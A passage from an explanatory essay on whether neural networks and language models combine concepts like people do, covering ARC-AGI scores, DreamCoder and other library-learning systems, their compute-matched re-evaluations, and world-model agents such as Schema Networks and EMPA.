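One way around this problem is to look inside the model. McCoy and colleagues use a method they call DISCOVER to test their formula, which pairs each element of a structure with a role. They start with a trained network that turns an input into a vector and produces its answer from that vector. For example, ten small networks learned to reverse lists of letters, such as Q M Z, and made no errors on lists they hadn't seen. The vector must therefore record which letters were in the list and their order.

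McCoy and colleagues then train a second model whose vectors must follow the formula. It learns a vector for each letter and each position, and adjusts them until its output is as close as possible to the original network's vector. They then replace the original vector with the second model's and check whether the network still reverses the list. If it does, the formula has captured what the network needs. This worked for three kinds of network. The method also worked for arithmetic, logic, computer code and language in the language model GPT-OSS, which they examined most closely.

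A network could keep track of order more crudely, by storing a separate vector for every pairing of word and position, such as "cats as subject" and "cats as object". McCoy and colleagues argue against this idea partly because it would require an enormous number of vectors. Better evidence is that the formula worked for "scientist" as a subject without being fitted on such sentences, which would be very surprising if the model stored each pairing separately.

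Other researchers have found something like stored operations in larger language models, though the small network that Tang, Lake and Jazayeri traced did not seem to have them. Griffiths and colleagues report that when a model is given a few examples of a task, such as pairs of opposites, one can extract a "function vector" from the resulting activity. Adding this vector to the model's activity elsewhere makes it produce opposites without any examples. Other mechanisms are more fragile. One circuit predicts "Mary" as the next word in "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", but it fails when the syntax changes slightly.

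There is now some direct evidence for symbol-like structure inside language models, which counts against treating "network" and "symbol system" as opposites. Griffiths and colleagues expect the truth to lie between networks that simply implement symbols and networks that make symbols unnecessary. They add that philosophers and scientists still have to settle when one system counts as implementing another.

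### Puzzles on a grid

Griffiths and colleagues also want tests that are unlike the training data and as fair to machines as to people. They consider puzzles with coloured grids promising. The best-known collection of these is the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC-AGI, which the researcher François Chollet devised in 2019. The solver sees a few pairs of grids, before and after some change, and must work out the rule and apply it to another grid.

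This invented puzzle is easier than most. G is grey, R red, B blue and Y yellow, and a dot is an empty cell.

```
     Example 1               Example 2               Question
 before      after       before      after       before      after
 R . . .     . . . .     B . . .     . . . .     Y . . .       ?
 . G . .     . . R .     G G . .     . . B B     . . . .
 . G . .     . . R .     G . . .     . . . B     G . G .
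 . G G .     . R R .     . . . .     . . . .     G G G .
```

The grey shape takes the colour of the corner cell, the corner cell disappears, and either the shape or the whole grid flips from left to right. Flipping the shape in place would give the same picture as flipping the grid in Example 1, but in Example 2 the shape moves from the left edge to the right edge, so the whole grid must flip. The answer therefore has two empty rows, then ". Y . Y" and ". Y Y Y". Neither example contains a yellow cell or this shape, so the solver has to apply "recolour" and "flip" to a new colour and shape.

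LeGris, Vong and colleagues (2024) tested 1,729 people on the 800 public puzzles of the original version, ARC-AGI-1, in *H-ARC*. Each person tried a handful of puzzles, with three attempts at each and no feedback except "right" or "wrong". The average score was 76.2 per cent on the 400 training puzzles and 64.2 per cent on the 400 harder evaluation puzzles, where people got 47.8 per cent right at the first attempt. About a quarter of the group dropped out, and depending on how they would have done, the true average on the evaluation puzzles lies between 55.9 and 68.9 per cent.

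LeGris and colleagues also found that 790 of the 800 puzzles were solved by at least one person. This measure is much more lenient because about ten people tried each evaluation puzzle. If only one person in five can solve a puzzle, there is still an 89 per cent chance that at least one of ten will.

How well people do on ARC-AGI-2, the harder set that followed, depends on the measure. The technical report *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) states that two to ten members of the public tried each puzzle, and at least two solved it. People can therefore solve the puzzles, but the average person would not score 100 per cent. The forum post *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* notes that the ARC website gives an average of 60 per cent, without making clear which puzzles the figure covers.

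In 2024, language models were well behind people. The better of the two systems that LeGris and colleagues tested scored 42.0 per cent in two attempts on the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles, compared with 60.2 per cent for people. That system sampled about 8,000 programs from GPT-4o and voted among them, whereas people who solved a puzzle needed 1.4 attempts on average.

Machines have since caught up, even on the harder set. By November 2025 the best entry in that year's ARC Prize competition had solved 24 per cent of the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, at $0.20 each. When ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the competition, published those results, it listed Anthropic's Opus 4.5 as the best commercial model, with 37.6 per cent at $2.20 a puzzle. GPT-5.2 then scored 52.9 per cent at $1.90 a puzzle. The human testers had earned $5 a puzzle plus a fee for turning up. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026)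 reports that four teams passed 85 per cent on the private puzzles in December 2026. The best entry, Yi-Chia Chen's Fields Model, scored 91.25 per cent.

This is far above the only average available for people. But the people who built the winning systems knew the test's format very well, while the participants in LeGris and colleagues' study had solved one practice puzzle. Faisal attributes the progress to symbolic reasoning and test-time adaptation, in which the system is adjusted to the material while it takes the test. So the scores show that machines can find and combine the rules in these puzzles, but are weaker evidence about whether they do it as people do.

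In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argues that researchers don't yet have adequate methods for measuring machine cognition. She suggests borrowing from psychologists who study babies and animals, and mentions Clever Hans, a horse from the early 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic. Changing the conditions showed that he was watching the people around him for signs that he should stop tapping his hoof. LeGris and colleagues recorded every step people took on the grid and asked them to put the rule into words. Comparing these records with a model's mistakes and explanations would tell us more than another score.

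### A new animal from one picture

General models can also be tested on few-shot learning of visual concepts, the ability that BPL modelled for handwriting. In *What Makes a Gavagai?*, Ogata, Nishimura and Nakashima (2026) show a model one picture of an unfamiliar kind of animal and a few pictures of other kinds, then have it sort new pictures. The title refers to the philosopher W. V. Quine's example of a linguist who hears the word "gavagai" as a rabbit runs past and wonders what exactly it means.

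Suppose the animal in the picture is cat-shaped, furry and striped. The concept might require any one of these attributes, any two or all three, which makes seven possibilities. Learning that a furry, cat-shaped animal with spots is not a gavagai rules out "furry", "cat-shaped" and "furry and cat-shaped". Four possibilities remain, and all of them include stripes.

The researchers generated pictures of such animals and scored models by balanced accuracy. This is the average of a model's accuracy on animals that belong to the concept and its accuracy on those that don't, so guessing gives 50 per cent. With no other guidance, GPT-6.1 Terra scored 71.4 per cent and Gemini 4 Argon 74.8 per cent. When the instructions added that a single attribute (a shape, a texture or a pattern) defines the concept, the models scored 88.6 and 90.4 per cent.

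Ogata and colleagues conclude that even strong models struggle to identify which hypotheses to consider, but the test may be a little harsh. Without the extra instructions, the example above doesn't determine whether a striped fish is a gavagai. It is one if the concept is "striped" and isn't if the concept is "striped and cat-shaped", but the benchmark accepts only the first answer. A model with a prior favoring concepts that combine several attributes would be marked wrong, even though that prior is reasonable. People might answer the same way, but the main comparison doesn't include any.

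Models that anyone can download did much worse, scoring at most 67.1 per cent even with the extra instructions. Most of them made no errors when the researchers gave them the rule, so they could apply a concept but had trouble finding it. Some still had trouble when the researchers listed the correct attributes of every picture, so misreading the pictures wasn't their only problem.

Ogata and colleagues also used photographs of 297 species that biologists had described since 2025, so the models were unlikely to have seen much about them. GPT-6.1 Terra scored 97.5 per cent when the other animals shared only the species' phylum, the broadest group in the test, and 75.7 per cent when they came from the same genus. The strongest models in this test can therefore learn a new kind of animal from one picture fairly well, but they have more trouble when it closely resembles its relatives, as most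 people who aren't biologists presumably would.

### Proving old conjectures

In 2026 language models also began to prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) mentions one, the cycle double cover conjecture, which GPT-5.6 Sol proved. The conjecture is about networks of points and lines in which removing any single line never cuts one part off from another. It says that in every such network one can choose closed loops that together run along each line exactly twice. On a cube, the outlines of the six faces do this, because each edge borders two faces.

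Each step of a proof must follow from earlier steps by accepted rules, so a new proof is a new arrangement of parts that mathematicians already had. To find a proof that specialists had missed, the model had to combine known ideas in a way nobody had managed before. It could not have remembered the proof, because none existed. This is strong evidence of productivity, and it is hard to reconcile with the view that language models only repeat combinations from their training text.

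Proving the conjecture doesn't show that the model combines concepts reliably, since a search for a proof can fail any number of times and needs to succeed only once. Systematicity, in Fodor and Pylyshyn's sense, concerns what a mind can do routinely, so a child who followed "skip backwards" on one try in a hundred wouldn't have it. The model also scored poorly at first on a set of simple puzzle games, though OpenAI traced much of this to settings that discarded its earlier reasoning.

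Fodor argued that learners can recombine their concepts but can't acquire more powerful ones. To learn a concept, he thought, one has to form a hypothesis about it, and a hypothesis can only use concepts one already has. He was arguing against the psychologist Jean Piaget, who thought that children do acquire more powerful concepts as they develop.

### A world without zero

In *Nothing from Something*, Zeng, Griffiths and Lake (2026) taught networks to add and subtract single digits, in problems such as 4 + 9 − 8 + 8 = 13, but removed every problem that contained zero as a number or had zero as its answer. The symbol 0 appeared only as the last digit of answers such as 10 and 20. The researchers then tested whether the networks could solve problems such as 3 − 3 and 2 + 6 + 0.

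The main networks were the size of GPT-2, with 124 million weights. The researchers first trained some of them on ordinary English text, after removing mathematical symbols and turning most numbers into words. They wanted to test a suggestion from developmental psychology that language helps children reach new concepts by giving them words whose meaning they fill in later.

None of the networks learned to handle zero on its own, with or without training on English. Two larger models with about a billion weights also failed. The networks improved quickly when the researchers mixed some problems with zero into the 10,000 training problems. The network trained on English got more than 60 per cent of the test right with 64 such problems, and more than 90 per cent with 1,024. Training on English roughly halved the number of examples a network needed.

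When Zeng and colleagues removed other digits instead of 0, the network did better with 4 and 5 than with digits near the ends of the range, and 9 was about as hard as 0. They suggest that the network can fill a gap between familiar numbers but has trouble going beyond them. The MLC network had similar trouble with repeating a colour once or nine times.

People might not have found zero easily either. Babylonian scribes came to mark an empty place in a number, as we do in 3601, without treating the mark as a number itself, and the rules for calculating with zero date from the Indian mathematician Brahmagupta in 628. The test also resembles the "jump" test, since nothing in the training problems shows the network what adding 0 does. A learner who understood place value might work it out from the way 10 follows 9, but the researchers tested only networks. The result shows that a network can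 do arithmetic well without the idea of number that would let it work out where zero belongs. It doesn't settle what a frontier model could discover, because these networks were small by current standards and could not write out their reasoning before answering.

### Trillions of words

Someone who has never encountered zero could probably learn it from a sentence and two or three sums. The network needed dozens of examples, even though it had already trained on far more English than anyone hears. One of the billion-weight models that Zeng and colleagues tested had training material that included up to nine trillion tokens. If each token counts as a word, that is 90,000 to 900,000 times the 10 million to 100 million words a person needs to learn a language.

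Comparing a large model's training with a child's learning is somewhat unfair to the model. Children also see, touch and move, and evolution may have given them some of what a network has to learn from text. A large model ends up knowing many languages, several programming languages and a good deal of law and medicine, which no child does. Once trained, it can also learn a new task from a few examples. An adult learning an invented language in a laboratory is more fairly compared with a model that has finished training, and the gap between those two is much smaller.

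Large models train on far more language than a child hears, and networks that train on only as much as a child hears are much less impressive. Griffiths and colleagues say that networks trained on videos from children's head cameras don't yet have strong symbolic abilities. The researchers leave open whether a network needs long experience of symbolic systems, such as computer code, to become compositional. Children learn some symbolic systems at school, but they can combine words long before they start.

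Small networks can sometimes do well with little data if the task is narrow. *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, by the engineer Mithil Vakde, describes a small transformer trained from scratch on about a thousand ARC puzzles in an hour and a half. It also trained on the worked examples of the test puzzles, with the answers hidden. It scored 44 per cent on the public evaluation puzzles, where people average 64. Vakde says that every concept those puzzles need also occurs in the training set, so this much data can be enough for recombining a fixed set of concepts. On the harder ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, the network scored 7 per cent.

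A theory of the mind has to explain how people get from their experience to their abilities. A language model might be a good description of what an adult can do but a bad explanation of how she learned to do it, because no child could learn the way the model did. People and language models also seem to start with different priors, and people's prior is much of what Lake and Tenenbaum wanted to explain.

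Someone who uses a model to write software has no reason to care how much text it trained on, because the company that made it paid for the training once and millions of people can use the result. The amount of data matters to engineers mainly when they can't get more, for instance when a robot has to deal with an unfamiliar machine or a biologist has one photograph of a new species.

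## Can a machine build its own library of reusable concepts?

A learner that can't get more data needs a good prior. In BPL, the model of handwriting, much of the prior came from the designers, who fixed the stock of pen movements in advance. Library learning lets a system add to its own stock by finding program fragments that recur in solved problems and storing them as new building blocks, so that later solutions can be shorter. A stored fragment often has open slots, which makes it a schema that nobody wrote in advance. For example, a fragment that draws a shape n times around a circle has one slot for the shape and another for n.

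Tenenbaum helped build DreamCoder, the best-known system of this kind. *DreamCoder* (Ellis, Wong and colleagues, 2020) presented it as a step towards machines that build up expertise as people do. A conference paper of the same name (Ellis, Wong and colleagues, 2021) gave a fuller account of the mathematics.

### Waking, compressing, dreaming

DreamCoder starts with a simple programming language and 100 to 200 problems of the same general type. One problem might show that [7 2 3] becomes [4 3 8] and that [3 8] becomes [9 4]. DreamCoder has to write a program that does the same to any list, here by adding one to every number and reversing the order. It works through the problems in a cycle with three phases.

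In the waking phase, it tries to solve each problem by searching through possible programs, starting with the most probable, and keeps up to five that work.

In the first sleep phase, abstraction, DreamCoder looks for fragments that its solutions share and adds the most useful ones to its library. The shared part is often hidden. For example, a program that doubles every number in a list looks quite different from one that subtracts 1 from every number, because the arithmetic is in the middle of the code. But both can be rewritten as "do f to every item", with a different f in each. Programmers call this shared part "map". Each of the two programs has about 10¹⁴ possible rewritings. Listing them all would take centuries, but Ellis and colleagues devised a compact way to represent them that takes minutes to compute.

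In the second sleep phase, dreaming, DreamCoder trains a neural network to predict which library functions will solve a given problem. A couple of hundred problems are too few to train a network, so half of the training uses imaginary ones. To make one, DreamCoder combines library functions at random, runs the resulting program, and treats the output as a new problem. In the next waking phase, DreamCoder uses the network's predictions to choose which programs to try first. As the library improves, the imaginary problems become more like real ones, so the network improves too.

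### What a library costs and saves

DreamCoder looks for the library L that makes this quantity as large as possible:

P(L) × ∏ Σ P(x | ρ) × P(ρ | L)

Here x is a problem and ρ (rho) is a program. The product runs over all the problems, and the sum runs over programs that might solve each one (in practice, the five that DreamCoder has kept). P(L) is the prior probability of the library, which falls as the library gets longer. P(ρ | L) is the prior probability of a program written with that library, which falls as the program gets longer. P(x | ρ) is 1 if the program gives the right outputs and 0 if it doesn't. The formula resembles the one for BPL, in which many handwritten examples share one program for a character. Here many problems share one library, so the system is learning its prior over programs.

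Since length lowers both priors, the best library is roughly the one that makes the library and all the solutions shortest in total. Grand, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *LILO*, write the quantity to minimise when adding a fragment f as

|f| + Σ |program rewritten with f|

where the bars mean length. Suppose three programs of 10 tokens each share a fragment of 6 tokens. Written out in full, they take 30 tokens. Storing the fragment costs 6, but each program then needs only its other 4 tokens and one more to call the fragment. The total is 6 + 3 × 5 = 21. If only one program contains the fragment, the total is 6 + 5 = 11, which is worse than leaving the program's 10 tokens alone. In general, a fragment of k tokens that appears n times saves n × (k − 1) − k tokens. A 6-token fragment pays for itself at its second appearance, and a 2-token fragment only at its third.

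A library also affects how long the search takes. Suppose it holds 10 functions and the solution to a problem uses six of them in a row. A blind search may have to go through 10⁶ (one million) combinations. If three of the six become a single new function, the solution has only four parts, chosen from 11 functions, which gives 11⁴ = 14,641 combinations. A problem that has no use for the new function still needs six parts, so the number of combinations rises to 11⁶, or about 1.77 million. With twenty useless additions instead of one, it would be 30⁶, or 729 million.

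Palmarini, Lucas and Siddharth (2023), in *Bayesian Program Learning by Decompiling Amortized Knowledge*, describe adding functions to the library as trading search depth for breadth. Programs become shorter, but the search has more functions to choose from at each step. DreamCoder's neural network offsets the extra breadth by steering the search away from functions that are unlikely to help.

### What DreamCoder learned

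DreamCoder learned to sort lists by building new functions from ones it had already learned. It first learned a function that filters a list, then used it to write one that finds the largest number, and used that to write one that finds the nth largest. It could then sort a list by taking the nth largest number for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on. It found this program, which has five function calls, in less than ten minutes. In the original language the same program needs 32 calls, and Ellis and colleagues estimate that a brute-force search would take more than 10⁷² years to find it.

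DreamCoder attempted 108 text-editing problems from a 2017 competition, with ten minutes for each. It solved 3.7 per cent before learning and 79.6 per cent after practising on 128 other problems. The best program in the competition solved 82.4 per cent with an hour and eight processors for each problem. Given the same time and processors, DreamCoder solved 84.3 per cent. It used one library for all the problems, while the competition supplied a hand-made library for each.

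The library and the network depended on each other. When drawing pictures and building towers of blocks, DreamCoder solved nearly all the problems it hadn't practised on, while versions without the library or without the network never passed 60 per cent. The library also helped with few-shot learning. Given five American phone numbers, DreamCoder inferred their format and produced new ones such as (099) 242-2029. Without a library it produced strings like "?773) 726-6866".

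Ellis and colleagues also gave DreamCoder numerical data from 60 physical laws and mathematical identities, with only arithmetic and some list operations to start from. It built its own functions for working with vectors, then a general form for inverse-square laws, which it used for both Newton's law of gravitation and Coulomb's law of electric force. Its best run solved 93.3 per cent of the 60 problems, and the average run solved 84.3 per cent.

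Fodor would have said that DreamCoder hadn't learned a more powerful concept, and in one sense he would have been right. Every library function is a combination of things in the starting language, so learning doesn't let DreamCoder express anything new. But it could not have found the sorting program at the start, when the program's prior probability was almost zero. Learning raised that probability enough for a ten-minute search to find the program, and for a learner with limited time, that matters as much as being able to express it.

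DreamCoder also needs a suitable set of problems, with some easy enough to solve in its original language and harder ones that use the same ideas. Ellis and colleagues say that a set of easy problems about lists and hard ones about graphs would not work, because what the system learned from the lists would not help with the graphs. Starting with very little knowledge also takes a lot of computation. In one experiment, DreamCoder began with a few operations from the 1959 version of the programming language Lisp and took about a year of processor time to rediscover "map" and other standard tools from 20 beginners' exercises. Ellis and colleagues concluded that learning everything from scratch was unlikely to be the best route to AI. They preferred to build in a good deal of knowledge and let the system learn on top of it, much as Lake and Tenenbaum had argued in 2016.

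### Faster compression, and fragments with names

Comparing all those rewritings made the abstraction phase slow. Bowers, Olausson and colleagues (2022), in *Top-Down Synthesis for Library Learning*, replaced it with a tool called Stitch, which builds fragments directly. Suppose three programs contain these expressions:

3 + (2 + 4) × 2

3 + 4 × (3 + x)

3 + x × (2 + 1)

Stitch starts with a mostly blank template, such as "3 + ?", and fills in the blank step by step until it reaches "3 + a × b", which fits all three. Filling in a blank can only reduce the number of places where a template fits, so Stitch can work out the most that any version of a template could save, and drop the template if a finished fragment already saves more. Stitch was 1,000 to 10,000 times faster than DreamCoder's method, used about a hundredth of the memory, and found libraries that were usually as good or better.

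Stitch compares programs as written, so it doesn't detect that 2 × 8 and 7 × 2 are both doublings unless another step first rewrites 7 × 2 as 2 × 7. Bowers and colleagues showed that a small amount of rewriting before running Stitch recovers many such shared fragments in less than 2 per cent of the computing time DreamCoder's method needs.

Grand and colleagues built LILO by adding language models to Stitch. One model, OpenAI's now outdated Codex, writes programs from a description of the problem, and an ordinary search also tries to solve the problems. Stitch finds the shared fragments, and another language model names and briefly describes each one. The table shows the average percentage of new problems that each version solved over three runs. In the versions without a search, only the language model solves problems.

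| System | Editing text | Questions about scenes | Drawing |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamCoder, with language guidance | 43.9 | 94.5 | 28.5 |
| Language model, no library | 76.1 | 88.7 | 32.1 |
| Language model with unnamed fragments | 53.2 | 85.8 | 21.0 |
| Language model with named fragments | 62.9 | 88.0 | 21.0 |
| Language model and search, no library | 76.6 | 96.4 | 37.8 |
| LILO (search and named fragments) | 77.1 | 96.8 | 49.0 |

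The language model did much worse when the fragments had no descriptive names. Stitch labels fragments with numbers, so the model had to use functions with names like "fn_42". LILO renamed that function, which matched any vowel, "vowel_regex". Descriptive names recovered some of the loss on text, but the model still did no better with a named library than with none. The names and descriptions were also sometimes wrong. For example, LILO described a polygon-drawing function as doubling a length that stayed the same.

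The fairest test of LILO's library is a comparison with a language model that uses the same search but has no library, although Grand and colleagues emphasise LILO's lead over DreamCoder. LILO beat the model without a library by half a point on text, by even less on scenes, and by 11 points on drawing. The drawing lead is uncertain because LILO's three runs varied widely, with a standard deviation of 22 points.

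The same libraries helped far more when the system had no language model. Grand and colleagues gave LILO's finished libraries to a plain search, with no language model and no descriptions of the problems. It solved 64.3 per cent of the text problems, compared with 22.0 per cent in the original language. The figures were 92.6 and 29.1 per cent for scenes, and 41.1 and 0.9 per cent for drawing. A language model has already learned about vowels from its training text, so a function for vowels helps it little. Without the function, the plain search would have had to find the five letters by trial and error.

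### Do people store what was useful or what will be?

All these systems choose fragments that shorten the solutions they already have. Palmarini and colleagues point out that this can miss what new problems need, since a fragment that matters for an unsolved problem may be rare in the solved ones. Their version of DreamCoder uses the neural network to choose fragments as well as to guide the search. It measures how much of the difficulty of a program ρ a fragment f accounts for as

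n × log q(f) / log q(ρ)

where q is the probability that the network would produce something and n is the number of times f occurs in ρ. If the network would produce the fragment one time in a thousand and the whole program one time in ten thousand, the fragment accounts for three quarters of the difficulty. Because the network can make guesses about problems that DreamCoder hasn't solved, those problems can influence the library too. The new version learned faster than DreamCoder, especially when there were few solutions to learn from.

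People might also choose what to save with the future in mind. Hernandez Cano, Zareski and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Prospective Compression in Human Abstraction Learning*, using puzzles in which people build black-and-white patterns on a ten-by-ten grid. They start with a few simple shapes and seven operations, such as adding, subtracting and reflecting. They can save anything they make along the way as a "helper" and use it in later puzzles.

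Two groups of 30 people solved different sequences of patterns. In the first sequence, each of the 14 patterns extended an earlier one, so saving past solutions was a good strategy. The second had 16 patterns in sets of four. The four patterns in a set combined the same hidden part with another shape in four different ways, and none was a useful step towards another.

An example with invented numbers shows why the second sequence is harder for a system that only looks back. Suppose the system scores a helper by its size times the number of solutions that contain it, the hidden part has size 3, and each finished pattern has size 5. After the first pattern, the finished pattern scores 5 and the hidden part scores 3, so the system would save the finished pattern. After all four patterns, the hidden part scores 3 × 4 = 12, while the first pattern still scores 5. The system would favor the hidden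 part from the second pattern on, when it scores 6, but someone who expected more patterns of the same kind would have saved it after the first.

People completed 92.4 per cent of the patterns in the first sequence and 81.9 per cent in the second, and 58 of the 60 people saved at least one helper. They needed about four steps for each pattern, compared with about nine if they had built it from the original shapes. The number of steps hardly changed as the patterns grew more complicated.

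Hernandez Cano and colleagues compared people's helpers with those of six models, three of which failed to finish the puzzles. The other three were a model that looks back, like DreamCoder, and GPT-5.2 with and without a record of earlier solutions. The researchers calculated how much the helpers that people saved most often would shorten the whole sequence, including patterns still to come. In the first sequence, people and the backward-looking model both came close to the best possible choice. In the second, people again came close, and did much better than the backward-looking model and both versions of GPT-5.2.

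So people's libraries suited the coming tasks better than any rule based only on past tasks would predict. It is less clear whether people predict those tasks, because Hernandez Cano and colleagues didn't build a model that predicts them. People might just prefer to save pieces that look like natural units, and the hidden parts may have looked like that. The researchers used GPT-5.2 to approximate such preferences, but one language model at a low reasoning setting is a rough substitute for human taste. The human score also pools the most popular choices of 30 people, which removes individual mistakes, so a typical person's library was probably worse than the comparison suggests.

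### Skills that agents save for later

Agents based on language models can save their own code in the same way. Voyager, a 2023 agent that plays the video game Minecraft, popularized the idea. When it learns to do something, such as make a tool, it stores the program with a description and retrieves it when a later task seems to need it. Similar libraries soon appeared in other fields, including mathematics, where it is easier to check whether anyone uses their contents.

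Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2024), in *Library Learning Doesn't*, examined two such systems. LEGO-Prover turns proofs written in English into proofs that a computer can check, and saves small theorems, or lemmas, for later. Of the over 20,000 lemmas it had learned, only 1,233 were available to it in the final attempts that solved problems, and exactly one appeared word for word in two solutions. TroVE writes Python programs to solve competition problems and saves helper functions. Across 3,201 questions, it kept 15 functions and reused two, a test for prime numbers and a test for perfect squares, in three correct answers altogether.

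LEGO-Prover and TroVE had both beaten simpler methods in their designers' tests. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues then switched off reuse in each system. Without sharing lemmas between problems, LEGO-Prover solved one fewer problem in a small test of 12. TroVE did better without its library in three of the four areas of mathematics tested. Something other than reuse must therefore have been helping both systems.

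The advantage came mostly from extra computing. A system with a library usually calls the language model more often, so it gets more chances to find the answer unless the comparison accounts for the extra calls. Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2025), in *LLM Library Learning Fails*, found that one attempt by LEGO-Prover costs about six times as much as asking the model directly for a proof, or 14 times as much with the reasoning model o3-mini. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

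| Language model | Simple method | LEGO-Prover, same number of attempts | LEGO-Prover, same computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, all problems | 35.9 | 25.8 | 17.5 |
| GPT-4o, a fifth of the problems | 23.1 | 29.3 | 23.8 |
| o3-mini, a tenth of the problems | 19.4 | 27.8 | 15.3 |

Giving both methods the same amount of computing cut LEGO-Prover off after as few as four attempts, which may have been too few for its library to grow. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues therefore ran the simple method for longer instead. With the two GPT-4o models, it did as well as LEGO-Prover or better throughout, but they couldn't afford the full comparison with o3-mini.

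They also checked whether lemmas were useful as examples to adapt, as LEGO-Prover's designers had suggested. Lemmas that the system looked up did resemble parts of the solution to one problem, but they were no more likely than other lemmas to resemble parts of the solutions to two. So LEGO-Prover was breaking a problem into steps, which may well be useful, but the steps it saved were too specific to help with other problems.

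TroVE fared similarly when Sesterhenn, Berlot-Attwell and colleagues (2025) repeated its main test in *A Compute-Matched Re-Evaluation of TroVE on MATH*. TroVE's designers had reported scores of 20 per cent for TroVE and 12 per cent for the same language model without a library. The model without a library scored 24 per cent when it was given 15 attempts per question, as TroVE is. Sesterhenn and colleagues also corrected a flaw in how TroVE's code chose its final answer, which raised TroVE's score to 25 per cent. The remaining one-point difference was not statistically significant.

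Berlot-Attwell worked on all three studies, so they are not fully independent. But the designers of DynaSaur, an agent that writes its own tools and set a record on a test of general assistants, also reported that the agent rarely reused its tools. All this work used language models from 2023 to early 2025, and later models write much better code.

### When is a library worth having?

To build a library of reusable concepts, a learner needs tasks that share something it doesn't already have. DreamCoder's problems were designed to meet this condition. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues suspect that TroVE's did not, because the competition questions were very varied and Python's standard libraries already covered what they shared. For some problems, LEGO-Prover never looked up a lemma that it also looked up for another problem, so it had no chance to reuse one there.

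Making general tools may also be harder for a language model than using them. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues point out that language models do well with libraries that people have written. They suggest leaving the search for shared fragments to a program like Stitch, as LILO does, or training models specifically to write reusable code.

Even a good library competes with other uses of the same computing power. Sesterhenn and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Li and Kevin Ellis, who led the work on DreamCoder. It found that adjusting a language model's weights and then sampling many answers clearly beat LILO and another library learner. With this approach, the model stores what it learns from practice in its weights, where it may help just as much, but nobody can read it, check it or transfer it to another system.

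Libraries transfer to new problems of the same general sort. LILO's library helped a different kind of search, and DreamCoder's text functions worked on competition problems it had not trained on. There is much less evidence that libraries transfer to other sorts of problems. DreamCoder learned a separate library for each sort, and Ellis and colleagues left a single library for all of them to future work.

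Berlot-Attwell and colleagues want a test built from a known library, so that researchers can check whether a system recovers it. The pattern puzzles come close to this, because their hidden parts were chosen in advance. GPT-5.2, a much newer model than those in the tests of LEGO-Prover and TroVE, completed every puzzle sequence and saved helpers as it went. But it saved fewer helpers than people did, and its helpers would have shortened the work less than theirs.

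## Can an agent build a model of an unfamiliar situation?

DreamCoder gets examples of the right answer before it starts on a problem, but someone playing the video game Frostbite for the first time has to find out what the objects do and what counts as winning without any. Lake and Tenenbaum argued in 2016 that people do this quickly by building a world model. Researchers have since built agents that try to do the same, and on some games the newest agents need fewer moves than people.

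### Rules about objects

Kansky, Silver and colleagues (2017) made an early attempt at this in *Schema Networks*, using Breakout, an Atari game in which the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball into a wall of bricks. A network like the DQN learns which action earns the most reward in each situation, whereas their system learns rules of cause and effect, such as that the ball scores a point when it touches a red brick. Kansky and colleagues call these rules schemas. Each rule has open slots, so this one applies to any ball and any red brick, wherever they are on the screen.

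Each schema lists conditions that must all hold. The system predicts an event if the conditions of at least one schema hold:

event = (A and B) or (C and D and E) or …

It looks for a set of schemas that keeps this sum small:

share of wrong predictions + c × number of conditions

where c sets how strongly the system prefers simple rules. DreamCoder makes a similar trade when it weighs the length of its library. Since the system keeps the possible causes of an event separate, it can also work backwards. It picks a reward that seems within reach, finds a schema that would produce it, and looks for actions that would make the conditions of that schema true.

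Kansky and colleagues trained the system on ordinary Breakout, then changed the game and tested the system without further practice. The table compares its average scores with those of a leading model-free network of the time, which received the same information about objects.

| Version of Breakout | Schema Network | Model-free network |
|---|---|---|
| Paddle a few pixels higher | 41.4 | 11.1 |
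| Wall in the middle of the screen | 35.2 | 8.0 |
| Target that jumps elsewhere when hit | 21.4 | 6.9 |
| Three balls to juggle, no bricks | −0.1 | −17.5 |

The network had trained on twice as many frames, and its scores are averages of the best two of five attempts, so the comparison, if anything, favors the network. Moving the paddle up slightly ruined its play.

But Kansky and colleagues simplified the problem in important ways. They assumed that a vision system had already picked out the objects. Their learning procedure accepts only schemas that have never made a false prediction, so it can't handle a world where the same cause sometimes has different effects. All the versions in the table also have the same physics. The result shows that a causal model still works when the layout changes, but not that an agent can learn a new game.

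### A theory for each game

In *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning*, Tsividis, Loula, Tenenbaum, Gershman and colleagues (2021) took on that harder task in 90 games with an agent they called EMPA.

EMPA describes a game in a small language with three parts: the types of object and how each type moves, what happens when objects of two types touch (one may push, destroy or pick up the other), and what ends the game. With ten types of object, the language allows more than 10³⁷ games. EMPA gives them the same prior probability and uses Bayes' rule to favour those that explain what it has seen. It can learn fast because it assumes that all objects of a type behave alike, so one fatal collision is enough for it to avoid every object of that type.

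EMPA explores by planning ways to bring together types of object that it hasn't yet observed touching, even if that takes a long series of moves. Once it has learned enough, it uses the most probable description of the game to simulate moves and search for a way to win.

Tsividis and colleagues compared EMPA with 300 people, who knew only which keys they could use. Every object appeared as a plain coloured block, so nobody could recognise a key or a monster. The measure of efficiency was

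(levels completed / levels in the game) × (levels completed / steps taken)

A player who finishes all five levels in 500 steps scores 1 × 5/500 = 0.01. A player who finishes one level in 1,000 steps scores 0.2 × 1/1,000 = 0.0002, one-fiftieth as much.

EMPA was more efficient than people on about two-thirds of the 90 games, and within a factor of ten of them, in either direction, on 79. That is a loose standard for a match, but an improved version of the DQN was more than 100 times less efficient than people on 67 games. In one game, the player has to fetch a key and reach a door while dodging creatures. People and EMPA could finish it within 500 steps. The improved DQN took 100,000 steps to win four levels and hadn't won the fifth after a million.

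Much of EMPA's advantage comes from what its designers built in. It receives a list of objects and their positions instead of a picture, and the games are written in the same language that EMPA uses to describe them. The crystal experiments had the same weakness. Tsividis and colleagues say it is an open question whether their approach would work in worlds that fit the agent's assumptions less closely. They also doubt that so much has to be built in, and suggest that a network might acquire similar biases through meta-learning.

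### What became of Frostbite

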